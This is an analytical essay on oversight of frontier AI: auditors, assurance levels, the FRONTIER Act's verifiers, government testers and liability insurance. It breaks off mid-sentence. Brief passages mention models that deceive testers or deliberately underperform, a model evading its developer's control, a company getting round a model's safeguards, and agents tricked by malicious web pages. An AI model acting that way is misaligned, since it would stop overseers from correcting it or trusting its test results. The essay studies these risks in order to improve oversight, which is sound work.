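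OMB and the cybersecurity agency CISA released a common form for secure software attestation in March 2024. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the producer of the finished product had to attest, and if it could not, an agency that wanted to keep using the software had to ask OMB for more time. On each form, a supplier declared how it wrote its software. The government required the declaration, set its wording and threatened to stop using the software, but it did not test the product.

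OMB's director ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over investment in security, kept agencies from designing their own checks, and did not address insecure hardware. The memorandum makes each agency head responsible for assuring the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies may still use the form, or write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's software components.

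Lipner disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. A company with a mature security program would produce most of the evidence anyway. Lipner heads SAFECode, an industry body for software security, which mainly complained that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. The dispute is hard to settle because the memorandum gives no figures for what the attestations cost or how many breaches they prevented. Vought's best point is that a signed form about a company's practices can take the place of examining its product.

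The episode also shows how easily a buyer's condition can be removed. The common form was compulsory for less than two years. An earlier plan would have required agencies to collect it under the federal purchasing regulations, which are harder to change than a memorandum, but the Trump administration had already withdrawn that plan. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes this as the end of a government-wide mandate. Suppliers may now face different questions at each agency.

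In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI that includes a "procurement gate". Khan argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the gate and the framework's other main requirements rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The attestation form, by contrast, could draw on NIST's framework. A government that tried to buy only safe frontier models today could refuse a supplier, but it would have trouble naming the standard the supplier had failed to meet.

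### What deployers cannot see or afford

A deployer usually reaches the model through the supplier's service, so it can watch what the agent does but cannot inspect the training or look inside the model for signs that the agent behaves well only in tests. IMDA warns that it can also be hard to tell what information an outside supplier's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, and how it stores data. Deployers can ask for logs of the agent's actions and for access keys with narrow permissions. If the supplier refuses, even a deployer with no bargaining power, such as a small clinic, can give the agent less to do or withhold patient records from it.

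A deploying organization can hire expertise more easily than it can get access from its supplier. City Developments brought in a specialist, but a clinic with twelve employees probably won't pay for one, and it will probably also accept the supplier's standard contract.

Having each organization run its own checks would also duplicate work. If 2,000 organizations each spent 100 hours testing the same AI travel agent, the total would be 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, and much of the work would be identical. None of them would learn from the failures the others found unless somebody collected the results.

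Buyers can reduce this cost by sharing the work. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 chief information security officers met weekly in early 2026 to compare how they govern agents and published a joint toolkit. A toolkit saves other buyers from writing the same procedures, but they still have to carry them out. Sharing test results would save more. Hospitals could divide up the general tests of the travel agent, such as whether it obeys spending limits or can be tricked by malicious web pages, and each hospital would test its own mailboxes and permissions.

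Deploying organizations could also demand a certificate. If enough hospitals refused to buy an AI travel agent without one, the software firm would pay for a single assessment and show it to every customer. An insurer could also require a certificate as a condition of cover. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* notes that testing by a buyer can, in some circumstances, serve as the basis for third-party certification, so the hospitals' own results could count toward it. The buyers would decide what the certificate had to cover. A clinic too small to negotiate would benefit from the terms larger customers had won, though it would still have to check its own settings.

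Sharing the work of checking agents does not help people who are not buyers. A hospital may be satisfied with a hiring agent that fills posts quickly but wrongly rejects every nurse with a two-year gap in employment. A debt collector may be pleased with an agent that frightens people into paying money they do not owe. The debt collector may have intended exactly that behaviour, in which case a more skilful deployer would only confirm that the agent works as intended.

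Article 26 gives such people some protection by requiring the hospital to tell applicants about the system and report serious incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Both depend on someone noticing the harm after the agent has acted, and a rejected nurse may never learn why. These people can have a say before the agent acts only if someone other than the buyer and the seller sets the requirement or checks that the agent meets it.

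## The case for independent auditors

When a developer says that its model is safe, a rejected nurse, an insurer or a hospital choosing an agent cannot check the claim. Much of the evidence is in training logs, unpublished test results and records of meetings, and the developer has good reasons to keep some of it private. An independent auditor could read this evidence in confidence and tell everyone whether the claim is true.

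Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information should verify what developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security, and evaluate the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organizations that could gain business if auditing spread, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which assess models or underwrite AI risks.

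### Why publication is not enough

Suppose a system card reports that a model failed 48 of 50 hacking tasks. A reader may not be able to tell how many attempts the model had at each task, whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, or whether the company ran a second set of tests and left out the results. The company could publish more, but fully describing a safeguard would help people who want to break it, and fully describing the training would help competitors.

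Brundage and colleagues expect private evidence to become more important. Developers may keep some dangerous models for their own staff, which would leave outsiders unable to test them. They may also publish less about risks as criminals and governments misuse their models. More capable models may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests, which outsiders would find hard to detect from the answers alone.

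A company's own safety team may also face pressure to approve a model before a release date, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. An auditor who has seen several companies' work may recognize a problem that one company's staff have stopped noticing.

A single audit can save a model's many buyers from repeating the same checks. Audits also help careful developers, because without them a careless competitor can make the same safety claims at lower cost, and customers have little way to tell the two apart.

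Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that train frontier models or significantly extend what those models can do. When a developer removes a fault from a model, the fault disappears from every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company that builds on another company's model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model. Even if its model had been audited, the hospital's travel agent would still need its own assessment.

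They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest:

- A developer has many models. The public one may be well controlled while an internal version has wider permissions and weaker safeguards.
- The settings around a model change. A new tool or a looser filter can make an earlier finding out of date.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with pieces of it in several others.
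- A company may protect its public service well and its stored models badly. A thief who copied a model could run it without any of the safeguards.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour (including misalignment), information security, and harms that develop through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list missed only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very serious harm.

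### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends three years inside the company may both report that they found nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust.

Suppose a developer ran a hacking test five times and published only the best result. Without telling anyone, it also trained a second large model for internal use and made a small modified copy of its public model with the safeguards removed.

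**AAL-1, limited assurance,** is an audit of one system that lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The auditor also sees the model's written reasoning, receives a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor mostly takes the company's word for everything else, so the audit would probably miss all three secrets.

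**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months at least and covers one or more systems as well as the company's wider practices. The auditor sees samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, information on past incidents, and the company's unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, reruns some of the company's tests, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers receive. If the hacking test is in the sample, the auditor has a good chance of discovering that the company published only its best result. The auditor would probably miss the hidden model, because auditors at this level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

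**AAL-3, high assurance,** is a multi-year audit in which everything the company does is presumed to be in scope. Auditors can inspect the models' internal workings and the training data, monitor systems continuously, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also compare the company's total computing power with the amount its declared projects used. A large secret training run would show up as a gap between the two, but the small modified copy might use too little computing power to reach the threshold the auditors and the company had agreed on. At this level, someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

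**AAL-4, very high assurance,** is continuous and meant for a company that is trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would have full access to the organization and could inspect its buildings at short notice. Hardware would produce cryptographic evidence of what it had run, logs would reveal tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. This is the only level designed to find the modified copy, though a wholly new method of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and think such audits may eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

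| Level | Cost of an audit | When it might be feasible | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible | Minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Research and trials |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Research and trials |

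The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

AAL-1 was the highest level any audit had reached when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach it. Most evaluators had only ordinary user access and usually did one-time evaluations under confidential, ad hoc contracts. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. A developer could therefore say that third parties had tested its model even if the testing fell well short of AAL-1.

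The levels measure how far an auditor can trust the company, not how far anyone can trust a test of alignment. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. An auditor with complete access to an honest developer could still make the same mistake as the developer.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

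Developers can refuse an audit unless they have a reason to accept it. In April 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving those results. Developers could choose their regulator, and the government would supervise the regulators instead of writing detailed technical rules.

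In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 others, proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies overseen by government would certify AI developers. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted similar bodies, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs).

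California's SB 813, which failed, would have put a version of this into law. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court against claims that its model had injured someone. Legal protection is a strong incentive for developers to take part, but it weakens injured people's claims because of an assessment they did not choose and may never have heard of. That would have been hard to justify before any verifier had a track record.

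### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its size, and the larger companies also have all the duties of the smaller ones:

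| Developer | Threshold | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | None required |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO as well |

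In the bill's yearly audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed the safety framework it published, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's actual practices are good enough. If a kettle maker could set its own limit for leakage current and chose 75 milliamperes instead of 0.75, an auditor would have to report that a kettle leaking 40 milliamperes complied, but an IVO could say that the limit was far too high.

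#### The compliance audit

The auditor does not need a federal licence, but must have demonstrated competence and experience, and must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Because the developer may still pay the auditor, though not on condition of a particular result, the auditor remains dependent on a client.

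The auditor has a right of access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the work. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor cannot reject a weak framework, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

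#### The judgement of adequacy

To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The developer then chooses among the licensed IVOs and must give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems. Any security rules the developer imposes must be narrowly tailored. If the developer materially limits what the IVO can see, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report.

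The IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot delay bad news by asking for another draft. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company could release two new models between regular reports. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

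The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers. A model expected to speed up medical research could pass with risks that would disqualify a less useful one. The bill gives no method for comparing cures with a small chance of disaster, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

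Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, considers its lack of technical standards a strength because today's standards could soon be useless. That is a reasonable argument against writing test scores into law. But omitting standards leaves much of the decision about how safe is safe enough to the IVOs' plans, so a great deal depends on how closely the Under Secretary reads them.

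#### Referral and penalties

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The IVO cannot stop the model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a cosponsor.

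A developer that violates the rules on audits or IVOs faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as another violation. After 100 days the maximum would be $100 million, about 6% of average annual revenue for a company just large enough to need an IVO. Such a penalty could be far more severe than California's limit allows. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

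The IVO itself has broad immunity. If a catastrophic risk materializes in a model it assessed, people can sue it only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its computer systems could not recover their cost from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately misreported what it found. Without some protection, few organizations would risk a claim for billions of dollars in exchange for an auditor's fee. But with this much protection, the main threat to a careless IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

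#### What the bill misses and where it stands

King identifies two gaps. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the IVO requirement because it had little revenue. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill also covers only catastrophic risk, with almost the same thresholds as California's SB 53. Its definition includes some alignment failures, such as a model evading its developer's or user's control or committing what would be theft if a person did it, but only when the harm could reach those thresholds.

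Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but objects that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An annual auditor can examine a decision only through the evidence the company kept. The IVO's continuing access should help, though only with the largest developers.

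In September, OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 22 September, King was still urging the House to move the bill through two committees. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

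### Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are due to start in 2028, but they might never happen in that form if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this provision targets. Under the bill, states could still regulate how organizations deploy and use AI.

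Connecticut has chosen to pilot IVOs. A pilot cannot give national coverage, but it could produce a record of what licensed verifiers find and whether developers act on it, which the federal debate lacks.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the most powerful models, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer that signs the code may skip the independent tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is a sensible way to handle a shortage of evaluators, but a developer that does not want outside evaluators has little reason to search hard for one.

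Under the code, evaluators test a model, whereas an IVO would judge a company's whole approach to risk. The code does cover a wider range of harms than the California and New York laws. Brundage and colleagues find that it fully includes misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly includes harms such as emotional dependence. The two state laws fully include only information security and leave out emotional dependence.

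### The White House accord

The first broad round of outside audits in the United States may come from a voluntary accord with the White House, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and the administration was considering whether to make it binding.

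The September text gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

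The auditors have no set date for finishing. Desai's objection about who qualifies as an assessor applies here too, since a company could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm to test one model for three weeks. If the companies announced which AAL their auditors were working toward, outsiders could at least see how much each audit would cover.

The accord also omits the distinction at the centre of the FRONTIER Act. The companies will set the minimum standards themselves in January, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor who then checks only whether a company meets those standards is holding it to limits the companies chose.

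### Cost, leaks and scarce assessors

#### Cost

Cost is the weakest of the practical objections, at least for the companies in question. A developer that paid $600,000 every year for an AAL-1 audit would spend $1.8 million over three years, or 0.18% of the $1 billion in development spending that makes a company "large" under the FRONTIER Act. For a company that spends $10 billion, three years of AAL-3 audits at $5 million a year would come to 0.15%. The company's own staff would also have to spend time on the audits, and some of them would otherwise be working on safety. Delaying a release might cost more than the audit fees or the staff time.

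Even the cheapest of these audits could cost a software firm with 20 employees more than it earns from its only product, an AI travel agent. Brundage and colleagues do not propose such audits for companies that merely build on someone else's model, but extending the idea to agent products would require a much cheaper kind of assessment.

#### Leaks

An auditor with deep access could leak a trade secret or lose a copy of a model to a thief. A firm that audits two competitors might accidentally pass one's methods to the other. These risks grow with the assurance level, from AAL-1, where the auditor mostly uses an API and has little that a thief could steal, to AAL-3, where the auditor can inspect the whole model.

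Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Companies show confidential records to prospective buyers through "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of an AI developer could work on its premises and on its monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the operation. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models not in commercial use.

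These measures should make AAL-2 tolerable for most developers, but they are less certain to be enough for continuous access to a company's most valuable models. Still, thieves have taken research from at least two frontier AI companies despite their secrecy. An auditor who examines a developer's security could prevent more leaks than the audit causes.

#### Scarce assessors

The shortage of assessors is the hardest problem to solve with money alone. Khan and the Frontier Model Forum have both pointed to it, and the six companies that signed the accord now all need an auditor in the same month. The FRONTIER Act's timetable allows for the shortage. The duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. The bill allows another six months for writing the licensing rules, so the first compulsory judgement of adequacy could come 18 months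 or more after the bill became law, or never if nobody qualified for a licence. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

King expects demand to lead former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes to set up as verifiers. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the need for independence, because many of the people who best understand how frontier models are trained learned it at the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which protects independence but worsens the shortage of qualified auditors in the short run. They also suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for subjects such as biosecurity, so that no single firm needs every skill, and that the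 field set up an accreditation scheme for auditors.

Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill targets a "handful" of developers. A few good teams could audit that many companies, but they could not also examine every AI agent for hiring or travel built on those companies' models.

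## The case for government testers and for insurers

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose and pay the organization that assesses it. Some critics accept that outsiders should check AI models but want an assessor the developer does not hire. One proposal would give the work to government, which does not need the developer's business. Another would give it to insurers, who would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

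### What a government brings to a test

Some of the evidence about dangerous models is secret. To find out whether a model could help an enemy shut down a power grid, a tester needs to know where the grid is weak and what foreign hackers can already do without AI. Intelligence agencies know some of this and will not share it with every auditing firm. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that evaluations before release must involve agencies with access to classified information.

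Governments also have legal power. A private auditor or an IVO can only report a dangerous model, but a legislature could authorize a government tester to demand a model, test it and block its release.

A government laboratory gets its budget whether or not a model passes, and a developer that dislikes the result cannot switch to a more lenient tester.

### A rule drawn from nine auditing regimes

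These advantages would be wasted on routine checks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a rule about which audits public bodies should run by comparing nine regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. Their rule has three steps:

1. **Criticality.** Ask how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. If the answers are worrying, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardized.
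2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them most cheaply. Private auditors suit a large volume of audits that do not require sensitive information.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit those answers.

Private laboratories are suited to running standardized tests, such as those for kettles, but not to testing whether a model is hiding its intentions, because nobody has standardized a test for that.

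Stein and colleagues compared the industries by rating each on up to seven factors as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The factors include the four from the first step, market concentration and public concern. The researchers also estimated how many people each industry's public body employs for auditing, and how many an AI regulator would need if staff grew in proportion to industry revenue.

| Regime | Average rating | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
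|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – | – |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | – | – |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
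| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies do much of the auditing in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, but leave most of it to private firms for radio devices and financial accounts. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues give a range from 1.7 to 2.86. That range runs from below power grids to above nuclear plants, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is cannot use the rule to settle their argument.

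Stein and colleagues recommend that, if the risks are high, public bodies directly run tests that both concern threats such as biological weapons and need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and examine a developer's governance and security. Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public audit staff.

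The staffing figures are rough, as the paper acknowledges. The nuclear estimate starts with about 40 people who oversee a market worth about half a billion dollars, and multiplies that staff by more than 40 because the American AI industry was worth $25 billion in 2024. But a developer whose revenue doubles does not necessarily release twice as many models. The paper's separate estimate for individual tests is more useful. If the risks are high, expert probing of one model for dangerous abilities could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, while automated benchmarks would occupy one to three people for a week.

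The study also describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether that division keeps people safe. It does not cover products built on models, but by the same rule a private assessor would probably test the hospital's travel agent, since there are many such products and testing one does not require state secrets.

### What the American and British testers do

The US tester, part of NIST, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity,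 biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". The mandate does not list testing whether an American company's agent does what its user meant.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the center in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The new agreements allow the center to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Access to these versions is valuable because safeguards can make a model refuse a question about explosives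 that it could otherwise answer.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, began a second, classified process. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA set up secret benchmarks for hacking ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ninety days is longer than either gap between Anthropic's last three releases.

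Developers can decline to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. A hospital therefore cannot tell what would make a model fail the tests.

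The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than the American center, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million, though Sexton gives the American figure as $15 million. The British institute's access to unreleased models also began with voluntary commitments, but its work covers both how agents behave and what dangerous knowledge they have.

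### Proposals for vetting before release

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future AI "just like an FDA drug". Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, quickly played down the remark, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

Sexton's August memo makes a fuller proposal. Every developer of a frontier model would have to submit it for an independent evaluation of whether it is safe to release. If the model failed, the developer could not release it to the public. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Evaluators would publish as much of their reasoning as they could, and defenders of critical infrastructure could get a model before everyone else.

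Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could do the vetting. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act provides for audits and reports but never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, which is a real gap. But the memo doesn't suggest a test or a pass mark either, so its vetters would have the same difficulty as the IVOs in deciding how safe a model must be.

In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself require developers to submit their models.

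### Political control, pay and capacity

#### Political control

A government tester depends on politicians rather than on a developer's fees. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests, not after a systematic evaluation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, as Amazon's contact when it raised concerns about Anthropic.

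The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet it faced no such order. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The directive may still have been justified, but nobody outside the government could tell without published reasons.

The center's independence is also in doubt. In April the administration dropped its first choice of director within days of appointing him. He had recently worked at Anthropic, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer contact with the president could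 bring the center more influence and money, but that contact could also make it harder for the center to publish findings the president dislikes.

Supporters of government testing reply that better rules can limit this interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centers have secure buildings and do not need developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would help expose technical errors, though a president could still overrule the assessors.

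#### Pay and capacity

Stein and colleagues put the average American salary for a deep learning engineer in 2024 at up to $182,000, though leading AI companies can offer the best engineers far more. At $182,000 each, $10 million would pay for about 55 engineers, with nothing left for computers or an office. The budget of at least $100 million that Sexton wants would pay for about 550, which is consistent with the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues recommend.

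Staffing is also a constraint. The Brennan Center points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third while asking the agency to help set up the classified tests. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom the government can call on when several models need testing at once. They also suggest funding the testing partly through fees on the industry. A compulsory fee can avoid the auditor's conflict of interest if the developer cannot withhold it or choose who receives it.

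### How an insurer would assess a developer

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that the government could build enough expertise even to supervise private verifiers. Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do much of an IVO's work, but would have to pay when it got the answer wrong. The scheme has five steps:

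1. **Mandatory cover.** The law sets the minimum amount of insurance a developer must have. Regulators check that the insurer can pay and follows the usual rules of conduct.
2. **Underwriting.** The insurer examines the developer's models, their test results, the computing power used to train them and how customers will use them. It can hire the same specialists an IVO would.
3. **Premium.** Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim. Its expected loss is $5 million, so it might charge $6 million. If the true chance is 3%, the expected loss is $15 million and the insurer loses $9 million a year on average.
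4. **Conditions.** The policy can require security measures or repairs. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, triggers a fresh assessment.
5. **Claim.** If the model harms someone and the developer is liable, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit.

Weil uses car insurance to show how this can help people who did not buy the product. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay when drivers injure other people. An insurer can also benefit from safety work that no single customer would pay for. LawAI's example is a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gains only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gains most of it. Similarly, a company that insured several AI developers might pay for research that made all their models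 safer.

An insurance policy still differs from a certificate, because an insurer can decide that a model is dangerous and cover it anyway for a higher premium. If cover is mandatory, a developer that every insurer refuses could not operate, but a hospital would learn from an offer of cover only that an insurer was willing to take the risk at that price. The hospital would learn more if, as Weil also proposes, insurers disclosed their risk assessments and were liable for false ones.

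### Losses too large to insure

An insurer cannot lose more money than it has. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that much damage in a year. The expected damage would be $1.6 billion. But an insurer with $20 billion would go bankrupt long before paying the full claim, so its expected loss would be only $2 million, and its premium would reflect only a small fraction of the expected damage.

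Weil accepts this and limits the case for insurers to losses that private capital can cover. Several proposals would extend the limit:

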